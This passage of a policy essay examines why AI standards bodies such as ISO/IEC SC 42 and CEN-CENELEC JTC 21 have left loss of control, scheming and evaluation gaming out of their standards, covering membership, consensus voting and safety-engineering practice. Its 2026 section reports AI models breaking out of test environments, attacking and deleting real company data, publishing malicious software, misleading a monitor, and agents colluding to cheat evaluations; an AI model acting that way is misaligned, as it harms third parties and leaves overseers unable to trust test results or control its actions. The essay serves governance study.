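In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry that September. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* contains her 13 questions to the Commission, including one about how many JTC 21 members represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities.

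The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics. The internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs that expert. The Commission, which requests the standards, therefore cannot readily check the claim of corporate dominance either. It also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. It argued that those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and that the committee needs their technical knowledge.

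Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not settle whether companies shaped the content of the standards.

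### Who is missing

The fullest evidence on who stays away from standards committees comes from 50 interviews by Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. They interviewed people who write standards, members of competing bodies such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use standards. They used fairness in large language models as their example, and conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established problems.

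Interviewees identified civil society, small and medium-sized firms, and countries of the Global South as under-represented. Time and money were the main obstacles. One interviewee contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each figure is one person's impression, but an expert from a non-profit similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

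Researchers who study loss of control are not one of the three groups, and Roberts and Ziosi did not measure their presence, but the same obstacles would presumably affect them. A researcher who spent 18 months learning the procedures would also have less time to study models that change several times a year. It is plausible that committees lack expertise in loss of control, but the interviews support this only indirectly.

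Interviewees described several frontier developers, including OpenAI, as largely absent from standards committees. These companies had no tradition of writing standards and little reason to start, because a language model works without any agreed standard, unlike internet products, which needed common protocols to work at all. The developers preferred faster-moving organisations that publish similar guidance.

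Some of the companies with the most direct experience of testing for scheming had little part in the drafting, which complicates the claim that corporations dominated it. Microsoft and Google had people on the committees, and both have published frontier safety frameworks. But an employee who specialises in standards procedure may know little about what a colleague in model testing has found.

The treatment of bias offers a rough comparison. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Since then, the network of equality bodies and groups such as 5Rights and Algorithm Audit have participated actively in JTC 21, which has a project on requirements for managing bias. The committee gained expertise and developed text on bias in the same period, as the membership view would predict. However,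 the AI Act requires attention to fundamental rights, so the committee would have had to address bias whoever attended.

Participation has begun to change in advanced AI too. OpenAI states in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in SC 42, but does not specify which working groups it has joined or what it has proposed there. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing risks from advanced AI, is more directly involved in drafting. Its standardisation lead co-leads the project for JTC 21's risk management standard, according to the AI Standards Hub's profile *James Gealy*. Gealy also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which covers benchmarking advanced language models and red-teaming them, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

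That document could test the membership view, because a specification on testing language models is a natural place to tell evaluators to check whether a model has recognised the test. If the published text includes such a provision, that would support the view that committees had lacked the necessary expertise. If it does not, despite having an editor from an organisation concerned with advanced AI, the obstacle is probably something other than expertise. An editor has to write what the working group will accept and cannot add a subject alone.

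Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers who could not regularly attend meetings reopened questions that members had nearly settled. A safety researcher who attends one meeting is likely to have less effect than one whose employer pays for several years of attendance.

### What frontier developers ask for

More committee seats for frontier developers would not necessarily bring loss of control into a standard. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit that OpenAI helped to found, commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. The outline was part of NIST's "zero drafts" project, which uses comments from interested parties to prepare preliminary texts for standards bodies.

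The Forum asked for more guidance, including a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, and recommended using the draft as input to SC 42's work. It argued that a tester knows what to look for in a system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, because the system's inputs and outputs are tightly limited and its risks are well understood. But a general-purpose model has far looser limits, and its developers have trouble specifying its abilities and risks in advance.

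This argument would apply well to scheming and evaluation gaming, but the Forum's examples come from biology, cybersecurity, and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Its comments never mention loss of control, deception or autonomous behaviour.

Some of the recommendations also suit weapons and cyberattack risks better than loss of control. The Forum wants testers to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. A tester can compare a model's advice on pathogens with what a search engine or a textbook offers, but there is no such baseline for a model that hides its aims from its developer. The Forum also calls for subject specialists in testing. It gives microbiologists, virologists and biochemists as examples for biological risks but does not mention specialists in deceptive model behaviour.

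The omission suggests which subjects the Forum's members would raise first, but it does not show that they oppose this one, since the comments address a single outline and refer NIST to the Forum's longer reports. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can supply the starting text, and a standard close to that policy is easier for it to meet.

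If frontier developers supply their current testing practices in this way, standards will probably cover biology and cybersecurity in detail before they cover deception. OpenAI's account of its standards work has a similar emphasis, citing testing partnerships with the US and UK governments on frontier capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI also wants evaluators to disclose how they drew out a model's abilities and checked that the results were valid. Such disclosure could help expose evaluation gaming, although OpenAI does not present it that way.

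### Safeguards against capture

Supporters of the European process can point to the Commission's review of finished standards. Officials plan to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC to check whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether tests are reproducible, and whether requirements concern the product itself instead of the company's competence or resources. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

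This review is better at catching weak wording than omissions. Officials compare a draft with the Act, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not mention scheming or replication, so a standard that omits both can still pass. The European Commission also says it has no power to interfere with technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements.

The four designated organisations are another safeguard. They cannot vote, but some hold influential posts. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this work, but the funding is modest. ETUC's operating grant averages €366,000 a year and covers all its standards work, not only AI.

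These arrangements make it harder for companies to settle a text among themselves. They do less to bring in expertise on loss of control, because EU law reserves the places for groups that represent particular social interests. A trade union has good reason to concentrate on surveillance at work, and a consumer group on unsafe products, but no group is designated to represent people against a danger that would affect everyone.

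Corporate Europe Observatory had sources inside JTC 21 and was looking for corporate obstruction, but it reports no vote against a clause on loss of control and no sign that anyone had proposed one. The disputes it describes are about ISO/IEC 42001 and the definition of risk. Its main concern was fundamental rights, so it may not have asked about loss of control. If companies had blocked such a clause, outsiders might never learn of it, because the public cannot read the committee's minutes or working documents and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

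## The view that consensus voting removes contested risks

A clause on loss of control could also be dropped even if no company opposed it. Drafts in SC 42 and JTC 21 need the approval of national bodies, and a minority of countries can defeat them. Drafters therefore have a reason to leave out whatever that minority would refuse. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, because experts disagree so widely about how likely it is. If this view is right, adding safety researchers to the committees would change little, since the text would still have to satisfy the countries least convinced of the risk.

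Documents written without a consensus vote do go further than ISO standards on these risks. Under NIST's framework, organisations should stop work on systems that present unacceptable risks, and the EU's code of practice names loss of control as a risk. But these documents also differ from ISO standards in authorship and purpose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of voting. The voting rules and SC 42's record provide a more direct test.

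### What a proposal and a draft need

A single set of rules for ISO and IEC took effect on 5 October 2026, replacing a separate supplement for JTC 1, according to a circular from ISO (2026). The rules give most of the power to P-members, the national bodies that take an active part in a committee and must vote on its ballots.

A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also commit experts to the work. The second condition could be harder to meet for a specialised subject, because a country may support a standard on scheming but have no expert to send. Where only a few countries have the expertise, a committee can ask the management board above it to accept fewer than five.

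A draft international standard must pass two tests at both the enquiry stage and the final vote. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Every national body may vote at these stages, including those that only observe the committee or take no part in it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A technical specification, the type of document SC 42 chose for TS 8200 on controllability, has to pass only the two-thirds test.

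SC 42 had 49 P-members in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). If only P-members vote, the thresholds are as follows.

| Ballot | Votes cast | Two-thirds of votes | Negative votes that block | Approvals needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proposal or technical specification | 49 | 33 | 17 | 33 |
| New proposal or technical specification | 39 (ten abstain) | 26 | 14 | 26 |
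| Draft international standard | 49 | 33 | 13 | 37 |
| Draft international standard | 39 (ten abstain) | 26 | 10 | 30 |

For an international standard, the one-quarter rule is stricter than the two-thirds rule when only P-members vote. If 33 of 49 votes were approvals, the draft would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the other 16 votes would be against it, and 13 are enough to block it.

Votes from outside the committee can change the result in either direction. If all 49 P-members vote and 12 oppose the draft, it narrowly passes. One more negative vote from an observer would make 13 out of 50, or 26%, and the draft would fail. But outside votes cannot make up for too little support among P-members. If P-members split 32 to 17 in favour and 20 other countries also vote in favour, negative votes fall below a quarter of the total, but the draft still fails because it lacks two-thirds of the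 P-members.

Abstentions matter most when the subject is unfamiliar. The rules let a national body abstain, and one with no expert on deceptive AI systems might well do so. If 25 of the 49 bodies abstained, seven sceptical countries could block a standard, although supporters would also need only 18 votes to approve it.

CEN and CENELEC weight national votes by the size of the country. A few large countries can therefore do more to stop a European draft than they could in SC 42, where Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's.

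### How text can disappear before the ballot

Before a draft goes to ballot, it has to reach consensus in committee, and the committee's chair judges whether it has. The chair looks for "sustained opposition", which ISO/IEC define as views maintained at minuted meetings by an important part of the interests concerned and incompatible with the committee's consensus. Under the rules, sustained opposition is not a right of veto. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but if that fails, they may record the objection and carry on. If consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of P-members may be enough.

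A chair could therefore formally keep a clause on scheming that several countries disliked, but doing so could put the whole document at risk. A national body may not vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text, so a country that objects strongly to one clause has to accept it or vote against the whole document. In a 49-vote ballot, a clause that turned a few countries against a draft could defeat it and waste years of work on everything else in it. Drafters lose much less by deleting the clause or changing a requirement into a recommendation.

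Deadlines add to the pressure to remove disputed text. If a draft fails at enquiry, the committee can revise it and hold another vote, return it to an earlier stage, turn it into a technical specification or cancel it. A project ends if it misses its deadline, so an editor with a few months left will usually prefer to cut one disputed paragraph.

The rules also make it hard to add a subject late. A proposal states the document's scope, and expanding that scope later takes another two-thirds vote of P-members. An expert who joins a working group in its second year and wants a section on replication may have to persuade 33 countries as well as the other drafters.

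The most plausible part of the voting view is that drafters remove contested text before a vote, but this is also the hardest part to check. Working drafts circulate inside the committee, so a sentence can be added and removed without leaving a public trace. The support for this idea comes from the incentives in the rules and from general accounts of softened requirements, such as an expert telling Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying kept many ISO documents to recommendations. Neither is an example of drafters removing text about loss of control.

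### The votes at Versailles

*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records which countries objected to or abstained from each decision at the October 2024 meeting near Versailles. Of the 34 resolutions, 21 passed unanimously. Nine drew at least one objection, and the UK objected to six of those.

Six resolutions sent proposals for new projects to a ballot, and five of the six drew objections:

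- a framework for describing machine-learning models (the UK and US objected, and seven countries abstained)
- guidance on removing identifying details from training data (the US)
- a method for assessing the reliability of AI systems (Australia, the UK and the US)
- a template for documenting ethical implications (Germany and the UK)
- guidance on the quality of generative AI output (Australia, Germany, the UK and the US)

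The last of these, Resolution 360, had the most opponents. Four countries voted against it, including three of those most active in AI safety research, and four more abstained. The ballot opened on 11 November 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590*, a catalogue entry for the proposal, which passed despite the opposition. DIN's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications* lists the project as approved, with a start date of 17 February 2025. The project has made little visible progress since. *ISO/IEC AWI 25590*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), dates its registration to 3 February 2026, almost a year later, and shows no further stage.

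Not all of the other contested proposals appear in the business plan SC 42 issued a year later. The plan includes model descriptions among its new areas of work, but not the ethics template or the guidance on identifying details. It also mentions "resilience assessment", which may or may not be the reliability project under another name. The plan does not give every title, so a proposal it omits may still have been approved.

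These votes count against the simplest version of the voting view, in which a few objections are enough to keep a subject out. They are weaker evidence on whether subjects are filtered out earlier, because the resolutions cover only what reached the floor. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also gives no reasons for the objections. A country may have thought a proposal was premature, badly drafted or a duplicate of other work without finding its subject controversial.

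SC 42 has also approved work closer to loss of control. In spring 2021 it agreed to ballot the proposal that became TS 8200, and in April 2023 it agreed to ballot one for guidance on human oversight of AI systems (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). National bodies have evidently been willing to vote for projects about controlling AI.

### A list of risks written before anyone voted

A proposal for guidance on generative AI risks is better evidence of where the omission begins. China's national standards body, SAC, submitted *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* in April 2024, with a project leader from Alibaba. SAC argued that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 lack controls and risk sources specific to generative AI. The project was meant to fill that gap, and the business plan shows that it went ahead.

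The proposal's list of risks is fairly bold. It includes easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with malware, unethical content, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement and prompt-based attacks. It also includes the risk that over-reliance on generative AI could let people be manipulated. Elsewhere, the form mentions the possible loss of existing jobs. It does not mention scheming, replication or evaluation gaming.

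No national body had voted at that point, and no drafting group had bargained over the text, so consensus voting could not have removed loss of control from it. SAC may have left the subject out because it expected opposition, but it was willing to list weapons and job losses, which are also controversial. A simpler explanation is that the people who wrote the proposal did not think of loss of control as a risk of generative AI, or did not think it belonged in a standard. The working group could still add it, because the list is open-ended and the scope refers broadly to "risk sources".

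### The cost in time

Until October 2026, a committee chose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project. SAC picked 24 months for its guidance, with the first meeting due in January 2025 and publication in January 2027. The proposal form had gone out in April 2024, so the planned time from proposal to publication was 33 months.

Projects often take longer than first planned. At Versailles, SC 42 extended two projects by nine months and moved three others to a 36-month timetable. One of the three was ISO/IEC 25029, a standard on "AI-enhanced nudging", or using AI to steer people's choices. Its new targets were an enquiry ballot in June 2026 and publication in April 2027. The standard is one of the closest the committee has come to addressing manipulation, although nudging usually means influence that a company designs into its product, not a model deceiving the company.

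Even a modest subject, such as a classification of AI methods and capabilities, can take years. SC 42 agreed to put the classification to a ballot in April 2023. At its Versailles meeting, the committee moved the publication date to April 2027 over an objection from the UK.

ISO's new rules replace the separate timetables with a single limit of 36 months for every project to reach its final approval stage. An international standard can have one extension of up to a year, and projects that run over are cancelled automatically. A committee may also spend up to two years on a preliminary study before making a proposal, so an unfamiliar subject could take six years or more to reach a final vote under these rules.

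Much of this time is spent waiting for replies. Countries usually have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal, eight to comment on the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final vote. These periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to write and revise the drafts. But the chair can cut the proposal ballot to eight weeks or skip the committee draft, and a draft that passes its enquiry without technical changes can go straight to publication.

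AI developers release new models several times a year. In early 2025, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were recent enough for the UK AI Security Institute to test them for replication. A three-year standards project that began then would finish in 2028. By that time, a test written around those models' abilities would probably be useless, though a general duty to assess risks would still make sense. Slow procedures therefore favour the kind of standard that SC 42 mostly produces, which covers how a company should organise its work and leaves the tests to the company.

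Delay also explains some omissions, even where nobody disagreed. ISO/IEC 42001 came out before most of the laboratory evidence on scheming and evaluation gaming, which dates from 2024 and 2025. Delay is a weaker explanation for the projects SC 42 added in the year to September 2025, when that evidence was already appearing.

### The dispute over JTC 21's six drafts

Europe is a test case for what happens when a committee cannot agree on a subject it is required to cover. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to adopt standards for the AI Act by April 2025. Smith, who also leads a group on testing in SC 42, says they were due by August 2025. JTC 21 missed both dates. A new Commission request set a deadline of August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials.

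Consensus was one of several causes of the delay. According to the slides, it came from technical complexity, the time needed to build consensus and the number of experts new to drafting standards. Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also points out that such delays are common in Europe, where revising a cement standard has taken more than a decade.

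In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to speed up six of the most delayed drafts and finish them. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the drafts would skip the formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measure as exceptional and temporary.

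Within days, the leaders of several JTC 21 projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process and argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, explains that the fast-tracked texts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias in high-risk systems.

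The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 became the first published standard for the Act in July, after both an enquiry and a formal vote. None of the six drafts had been published by then, leaving about five months to meet the target. Comparing them with EN 18286 is a little unfair to the drafting group, which received the texts that were furthest behind.

Consensus probably does the most harm to subjects that are both disputed and legally optional. Bias and data quality, two subjects of the six drafts, were contested enough to delay the committee for years, but they stayed on its agenda because the AI Act requires them. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't require standards to cover loss of control, so a committee under pressure can drop it, or never take it up, without legal consequences.

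JTC 21's faster route would not obviously have helped a contested subject such as scheming. A group limited to experts already active in JTC 21 excludes a newcomer who studies scheming. If a country asked for a clause on scheming during the enquiry, its comment would go to the next edition.

### The case for keeping consensus

Defenders of consensus can argue that a draft that gets 37 approvals out of 49 has support well beyond one region or one group of allies. Any ISO or IEC member may republish the text as its own national standard, as India and Slovenia have done with ISO/IEC 42001. A member is more likely to do so if its experts helped write the text and its objections were answered. A rule on loss of control that only a few safety-minded countries supported might be stricter, but would have little effect on developers elsewhere.

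Consensus also gives the losing side some rights. Committees must respond to every comment, including those from partner organisations without a vote. Opponents can put their objections on record and appeal. These rights matter more for a harmonised standard, because the companies that expect to rely on it and the workers and consumers it affects have reason to want a say.

Stable text is another benefit. The rules forbid technical changes once the final draft goes out for a vote, and each draft gives a date until which users can expect the standard to stay the same. Companies can then train staff and auditors without worrying that the requirements will change partway through. Stability is less useful for evaluation gaming, because a fixed test could become easy for newer models to recognise.

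Finally, removing steps gives more influence to those already taking part. Few people do the drafting as it is, and a small drafting group makes it even easier for a company with full-time staff to shape the text. ISO and IEC's new adoption process, which replaces their old fast track, carries a similar risk. It lets a committee fill a gap in its own programme by adopting an outside organisation's document as an international standard. That document could be a good specification for detecting scheming, but it could also be an industry group's account of what its members already do. ISO says the process meets the World Trade Organization's consensus requirements, so such a document should still need broad agreement.

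A technical specification still requires a national ballot but is easier to approve than a full standard. If all 49 P-members vote, it takes 17 of them to block a specification, compared with 13 for a full standard. A specification can contain requirements, and the rules allow competing specifications on the same subject, provided they do not conflict with an existing international standard. Countries that disagree about how to test for deception would therefore not have to agree on a single method first.

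## The view that standards follow harms already seen

Membership and voting rules matter only once somebody proposes a subject. China's list of generative AI risks left out loss of control before any country had voted, and the way safety engineers work may explain why. They learn largely from accidents. They find out what injured people, write requirements to prevent it, and revise them after the next accident. On this view, committees have passed over loss of control because it has not yet hurt anyone. If so, they would be expected to take up the subject once it does, even if their members and voting rules stay the same.

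### Harm, hazard and risk in Guide 51

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), supplies the vocabulary and sets rules for anyone drafting a standard that deals with safety. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide defines "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm" and rejects the popular idea that a safe product protects people from every hazard.

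Loss of control is not itself a harm in this sense. An AI agent that switches off an alert and hides having done so, like the one at the certified company described earlier, may not injure anyone or damage anything. Its behaviour could still count as a hazard, because the definition of a hazard is very broad, but someone on the committee has to recognise it as one first.

The guide's procedure for reducing risk has five steps, and each is hard to apply to a system that acts on its own aims. The drafter first identifies the likely users and anyone else the product affects, with special attention to vulnerable consumers. This works for a ladder or a toaster, but an agent with internet access could affect people who have no connection with the product.

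Next, the drafter considers the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. An agent that breaks into another company's server to finish a task fits neither category, because nobody intended the break-in and no human behaviour produced it. The drafter could call the break-in a malfunction, but the agent may be performing its task very well.

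The third step is to identify hazards in each stage of use, from installation to disposal. AI developers may encounter loss of control earlier, while training or testing a model. Guide 51 has a clause on dangerous tests, but it gives laboratory staff as its example of the people at risk, and its remedy is a printed warning.

The drafter then estimates the risk, which requires a probability, and nobody can easily supply one for scheming. ISO/IEC suggest comparing the product with similar ones, but a new kind of AI system may have no close equivalent. They also treat people's chances of avoiding or limiting the harm as part of its probability. A system that deceives people reduces those chances, so an estimate based on ordinary operation could be far too low.

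Finally, the drafter reduces the risk until it is tolerable. The guide puts safe design ahead of guards and instructions because built-in features tend to keep working. AI developers cannot remove a tendency to deceive as confidently as a designer can round off a sharp edge, so they have to rely more on monitoring and limits on access, which resemble guards.

A committee can still write about harms that have not happened. The guide's list of information for drafters to gather includes accident data, recall histories, research reports and knowledge of possible future developments. According to a note in the guide, the absence of past incidents "does not necessarily imply a low risk".

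SC 42 and JTC 21 have also worked on bias in hiring, which falls outside Guide 51's definition of harm because it usually damages neither health nor property. China's proposal listed easier access to knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, which in April 2024 was a predicted harm rather than a recorded one. The view is therefore more plausible if "already seen" means "familiar". Poisons and epidemics have long histories, even if AI offers a new route to them. Loss of control is unfamiliar because no earlier product has had aims of its own.

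### What the Commission asked JTC 21 to write

In Europe, the Commission sets most of the agenda by requesting standards. The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). CEN-CENELEC refer to an amendment, M/613, to the original request, M/593. In law, the 2025 decision repeals and replaces the 2023 one, but it keeps the same scope. It lists ten subjects:

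- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a product goes on sale
- conformity assessment

All ten standards concern high-risk AI systems and must help to remove or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from a system's design and development, in view of its intended purpose. The European Commission defines risk as Guide 51 does, but by including fundamental rights it also covers bias. A legislator can evidently widen the idea of harm, but it has not done so for loss of control in this request. Under the request, the "state of the art" also need not include research still at an experimental stage.

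The request covers general-purpose models only indirectly. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's scientists, explains that the request excludes the Act's obligations for such models. But the standards should still work for a high-risk system that contains one. If a company built a recruitment tool on a frontier model, for example, its risk assessment could cover deception by the model as a possible cause of harm to applicants. The request would not cover the model's escape from its developer's test environment.

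The Act allows the Commission to go further, since Article 40 provides for standardisation requests on the obligations of general-purpose model providers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe the high-risk standards as an initial batch that others may follow. The Commission has chosen to try its code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. It does not appear to have issued a request for general-purpose models since.

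JTC 21 has also started projects on its own initiative. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists a draft on the competence of professional AI ethicists and an approved proposal on the environmental impact of AI. Neither is among the Commission's ten subjects. The committee evidently had time for work that the request did not require, so the legal scope doesn't fully explain why it had no project on loss of control.

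On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC accepted that some new proposals met a market need, but postponed any that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The postponement was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards had ended and the working group concerned had dealt with the comments. A country that wanted a European standard on scheming would have had to wait behind the overdue work on high-risk systems.

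### The case for putting present harms first

People who want standards to address existing harms first can still accept that loss of control is possible. They can point out that AI systems already help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. A biased system can deny an applicant any of these now, and the applicant may never learn why. A system can also expose a person's medical details, which cannot be made private again. If a standard could prevent some of these harms this year, its supporters see no good reason to delay it for a danger that experts dispute.

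The law also leaves gaps that only detailed standards are likely to fill. Galvagna's example is a biometric identification system, which must have an "appropriate level of accuracy". That phrase is too vague for a developer to implement, and without a clearer rule, people the system misidentifies may have little protection. Many rights advocates saw corporate interests as the competing priority, as in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, and loss of control hardly came up.

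Supporters also emphasise that harms already seen can be measured. A tester can compare a recruitment system's error rates for men and women, or check whether a dataset represents the people it will affect. Developers can then redesign a product that fails and test it again. Galvagna concedes that rights are harder to quantify than traditional safety requirements. Equal error rates also do not guarantee fair treatment. Even so, an auditor can test for bias far more easily than for hidden aims in a model.

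The best practical argument for this view is probably that committee time is scarce. The Commission's June 2025 decision set a deadline of 31 August that year, ten weeks away and a year earlier than the date in the Council's slides. In November, ETUC reported that working drafts on datasets and on bias were still "tentatively expected" the following month. At that month's plenary in Copenhagen, the Commission again stressed the urgency of the overdue standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. If the few drafters had spent a spring arguing about replication, workers and consumers would have waited even longer for protections Parliament had already voted for.

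This is a strong argument about what JTC 21 should have done in 2025. It is less convincing for SC 42, which has no deadline from the Commission and had 61 active projects that year. SC 42 made room for "AI-enhanced nudging" and a report on beneficial AI systems, so it could also have made room for a study of deceptive models.

### The case against waiting for a disaster

The opposing argument is that some harms leave no chance to write a better rule afterwards. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with industries that have long managed dangerous technology, and note that comprehensive risk rules often arrived surprisingly late, after an accident harmed the public and attracted attention.

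Their example is American dams. They say the United States first introduced safety guidelines and procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, through the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act. Several major dams had failed earlier that decade, including the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. The Act mainly authorised safety repairs to existing federal dams, and the government published its Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety in 1979. The guidelines therefore came a year later than they say, but still after the failures.

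Engineers knew long before 1976 that dams could burst, so ignorance of the hazard cannot explain the delay in setting common rules. This suggests that even a well-understood danger may not get such rules until people die. Committees would probably not move faster on scheming by AI systems, which is newer and more disputed.

After the Teton Dam failed, investigators could examine what remained of it, and the government could inspect other dams before they failed. Loss of control over AI might leave no later opportunity to apply the lesson. Behrens and Özcan therefore want risk thresholds for advanced AI, modelled on those of established industries, to be set before a disaster.

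Mature safety rules can rest on calculated harms as well as observed ones. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. No operator could run a plant long enough to confirm either figure by waiting for accidents. However, AI developers have nothing like the data that nuclear engineers use to calculate these risks.

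The time it takes to set a standard strengthens the argument against waiting for harm. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time from six years to four. Even at the faster pace, a committee that waited for a disaster would leave people without a standard for about four more years.

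The dam example is limited as evidence, however, because it starts with a disaster that happened and looks back at the missing rules. It leaves out feared dangers that never arrived, for which early standards would have wasted effort or locked in the wrong remedy. The example supports starting work before an irreversible harm, but it cannot establish how much committee time a particular AI risk deserves.

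### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI models affected real organisations in ways that earlier work had mostly studied in staged experiments. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests.

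Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A later search found a fourth, from January. In each case, Anthropic had given the model a fictional hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, gained access to several hundred rows of its data, and deleted records. It continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

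Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, which stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers later replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

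In July, Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions), but it later concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. The distinction matters because a faulty network setting is a familiar security problem with established remedies, while a model that explains away evidence of harm has no obvious place in current standards.

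The incidents still fall well short of loss of control. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they had done. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. But a model can mislead its overseers without intending to. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring methods would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

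The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took a series of unauthorised actions. So a configuration error cannot explain all of the year's incidents.

In what OpenAI called the "wiki incident", its agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI classed this as misalignment. It is a real case of evaluation gaming, and it involved cooperation between agents, which Anthropic had not found in its own incidents. Most of the visible damage was to the website, but the cheating could also have made the test results unreliable.

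The number of such harms known publicly depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on 21 incidents in Anthropic's published model reports, three in an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not disclose. Drafters of a machinery standard can consult injury records from hospitals and employers, but a committee on AI agents would depend on the developers to disclose incidents.

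### How standards bodies can respond

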